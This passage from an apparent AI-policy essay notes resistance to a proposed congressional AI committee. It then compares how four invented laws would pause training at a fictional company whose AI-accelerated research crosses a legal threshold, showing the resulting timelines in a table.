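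Luján's letter did not specify the committee's membership or detailed jurisdiction. Existing committee chairs also have reason to resist a rival committee. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the commerce committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Lau and colleagues report that some incoming Democratic chairs in the House were lobbying against a select committee there, and that Chuck Schumer, re-elected as Senate Democratic leader on 1 December, had not taken a position. Earlier AI working groups and committees produced little beyond basic proposals and road maps, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

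### One invented episode under four laws

In each version of the following invented scenario, only one of four invented laws is in force. On day 0, a federal measurement office reports that AI has made research at a company called Halyard 2.4 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The legal threshold is 2. On day 3, Halyard objects that the office's method counts gains from extra computing power as gains from AI, and that the true figure is 1.8. Intelligence agencies believe that a rival state is three months behind. Congress leaves to campaign on day 25, the election is on day 60, and Congress returns on day 68.

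Under the automatic law, the office has until day 20 to correct errors in its data or arithmetic, but it cannot change the method. It finds no errors, so from day 21 Halyard can no longer start large training runs or introduce new models into its research. The restriction continues through the election until day 81, unless a court suspends it or Congress repeals it before leaving on day 25. The law takes no account of the rival, whose work continues, so a three-month lead could shrink to about one month.

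Under the standby law, the commerce secretary could order the same restriction on day 1. But Halyard's objection gives him a respectable reason to order a second study first, and that study arrives on day 50. The election is then ten days away, and the president does not want to explain why he is slowing an American company while a rival catches up. The secretary issues the order on day 65, five days after the election. He might never have issued it, since doing nothing was enough to block the restriction.

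**The discretionary law** requires the office to inform the president and leaves the rest to him. On day 4 he telephones Halyard's chief executive, who promises not to start the company's largest training run for a month. He can also offer the rival state a mutual slowdown. The promise is the fastest of the four responses, but it is not binding. On day 25, after hearing that the rival has begun a large run, Halyard starts its own. The president can impose a binding measure only if an existing statute allows it.

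Under the mixed law, a holding measure with the same restrictions begins on day 7 unless the secretary publishes a decision to replace it. To do so, he must share a written intelligence assessment with the leaders of both parties, and he must then at least send outside evaluators into the company. Halyard's objection does not pause the deadlines, but an independent auditor has to rule on it by day 28. The auditor's review is the costly verification in Halac and Yared's model, with a deadline added. The measure ends on day 37, though the secretary can renew it once for 30 days. After that, only Congress can extend it.

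The secretary does nothing in the first week, so the measure begins. Under the standby law the same inaction had prevented it.

| Law | First measure | How someone can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Day 21, binding | The office corrects an error by day 20; later, a court order or a new law |
| Standby | Day 65, binding | The secretary does nothing; after the order, he withdraws it or a court suspends it |
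| Discretionary | Day 4, voluntary | Halyard breaks its promise, as it does on day 25 |
| Mixed | Day 7, binding | The secretary publishes a lighter measure; the auditor accepts Halyard's objection; a court order or a new law |

Which law does best depends on whether Halyard is right. If it is wrong and software quality doubles every 4.5 months, the mixed law does best. Halyard's software would improve by about 4% before that law took effect, compared with 11% before the automatic law did and 39% before the secretary used the standby power. If Halyard is right, the standby law does best, because the second study shows that no order is needed. The mixed law would mistakenly hold the company back for 21 days, until the auditor reports. The automatic law would hold it back for 60 days unless a court intervenes, because the error is in the method rather than the arithmetic.

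The order of steps in the mixed law also matters. If its drafters had copied the base-closure procedure, Congress would have had 45 days to object before the measure began. Because that count excludes recesses of more than three days, it would have stopped on day 25, resumed on day 68 and ended on day 88, four weeks after the election. Starting the measure first and letting Congress object afterwards avoids this delay.

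Expiry is a problem because the secretary can let the pause end on day 37 by doing nothing, just as he let it begin on day 7. He probably will, since the election will then be 23 days away. A first period of 60 days would extend the pause past the election, to day 67. If the alarm was false, the auditor would still end the pause on day 28, but if it was real, Halyard would lose another month of its lead over the rival.
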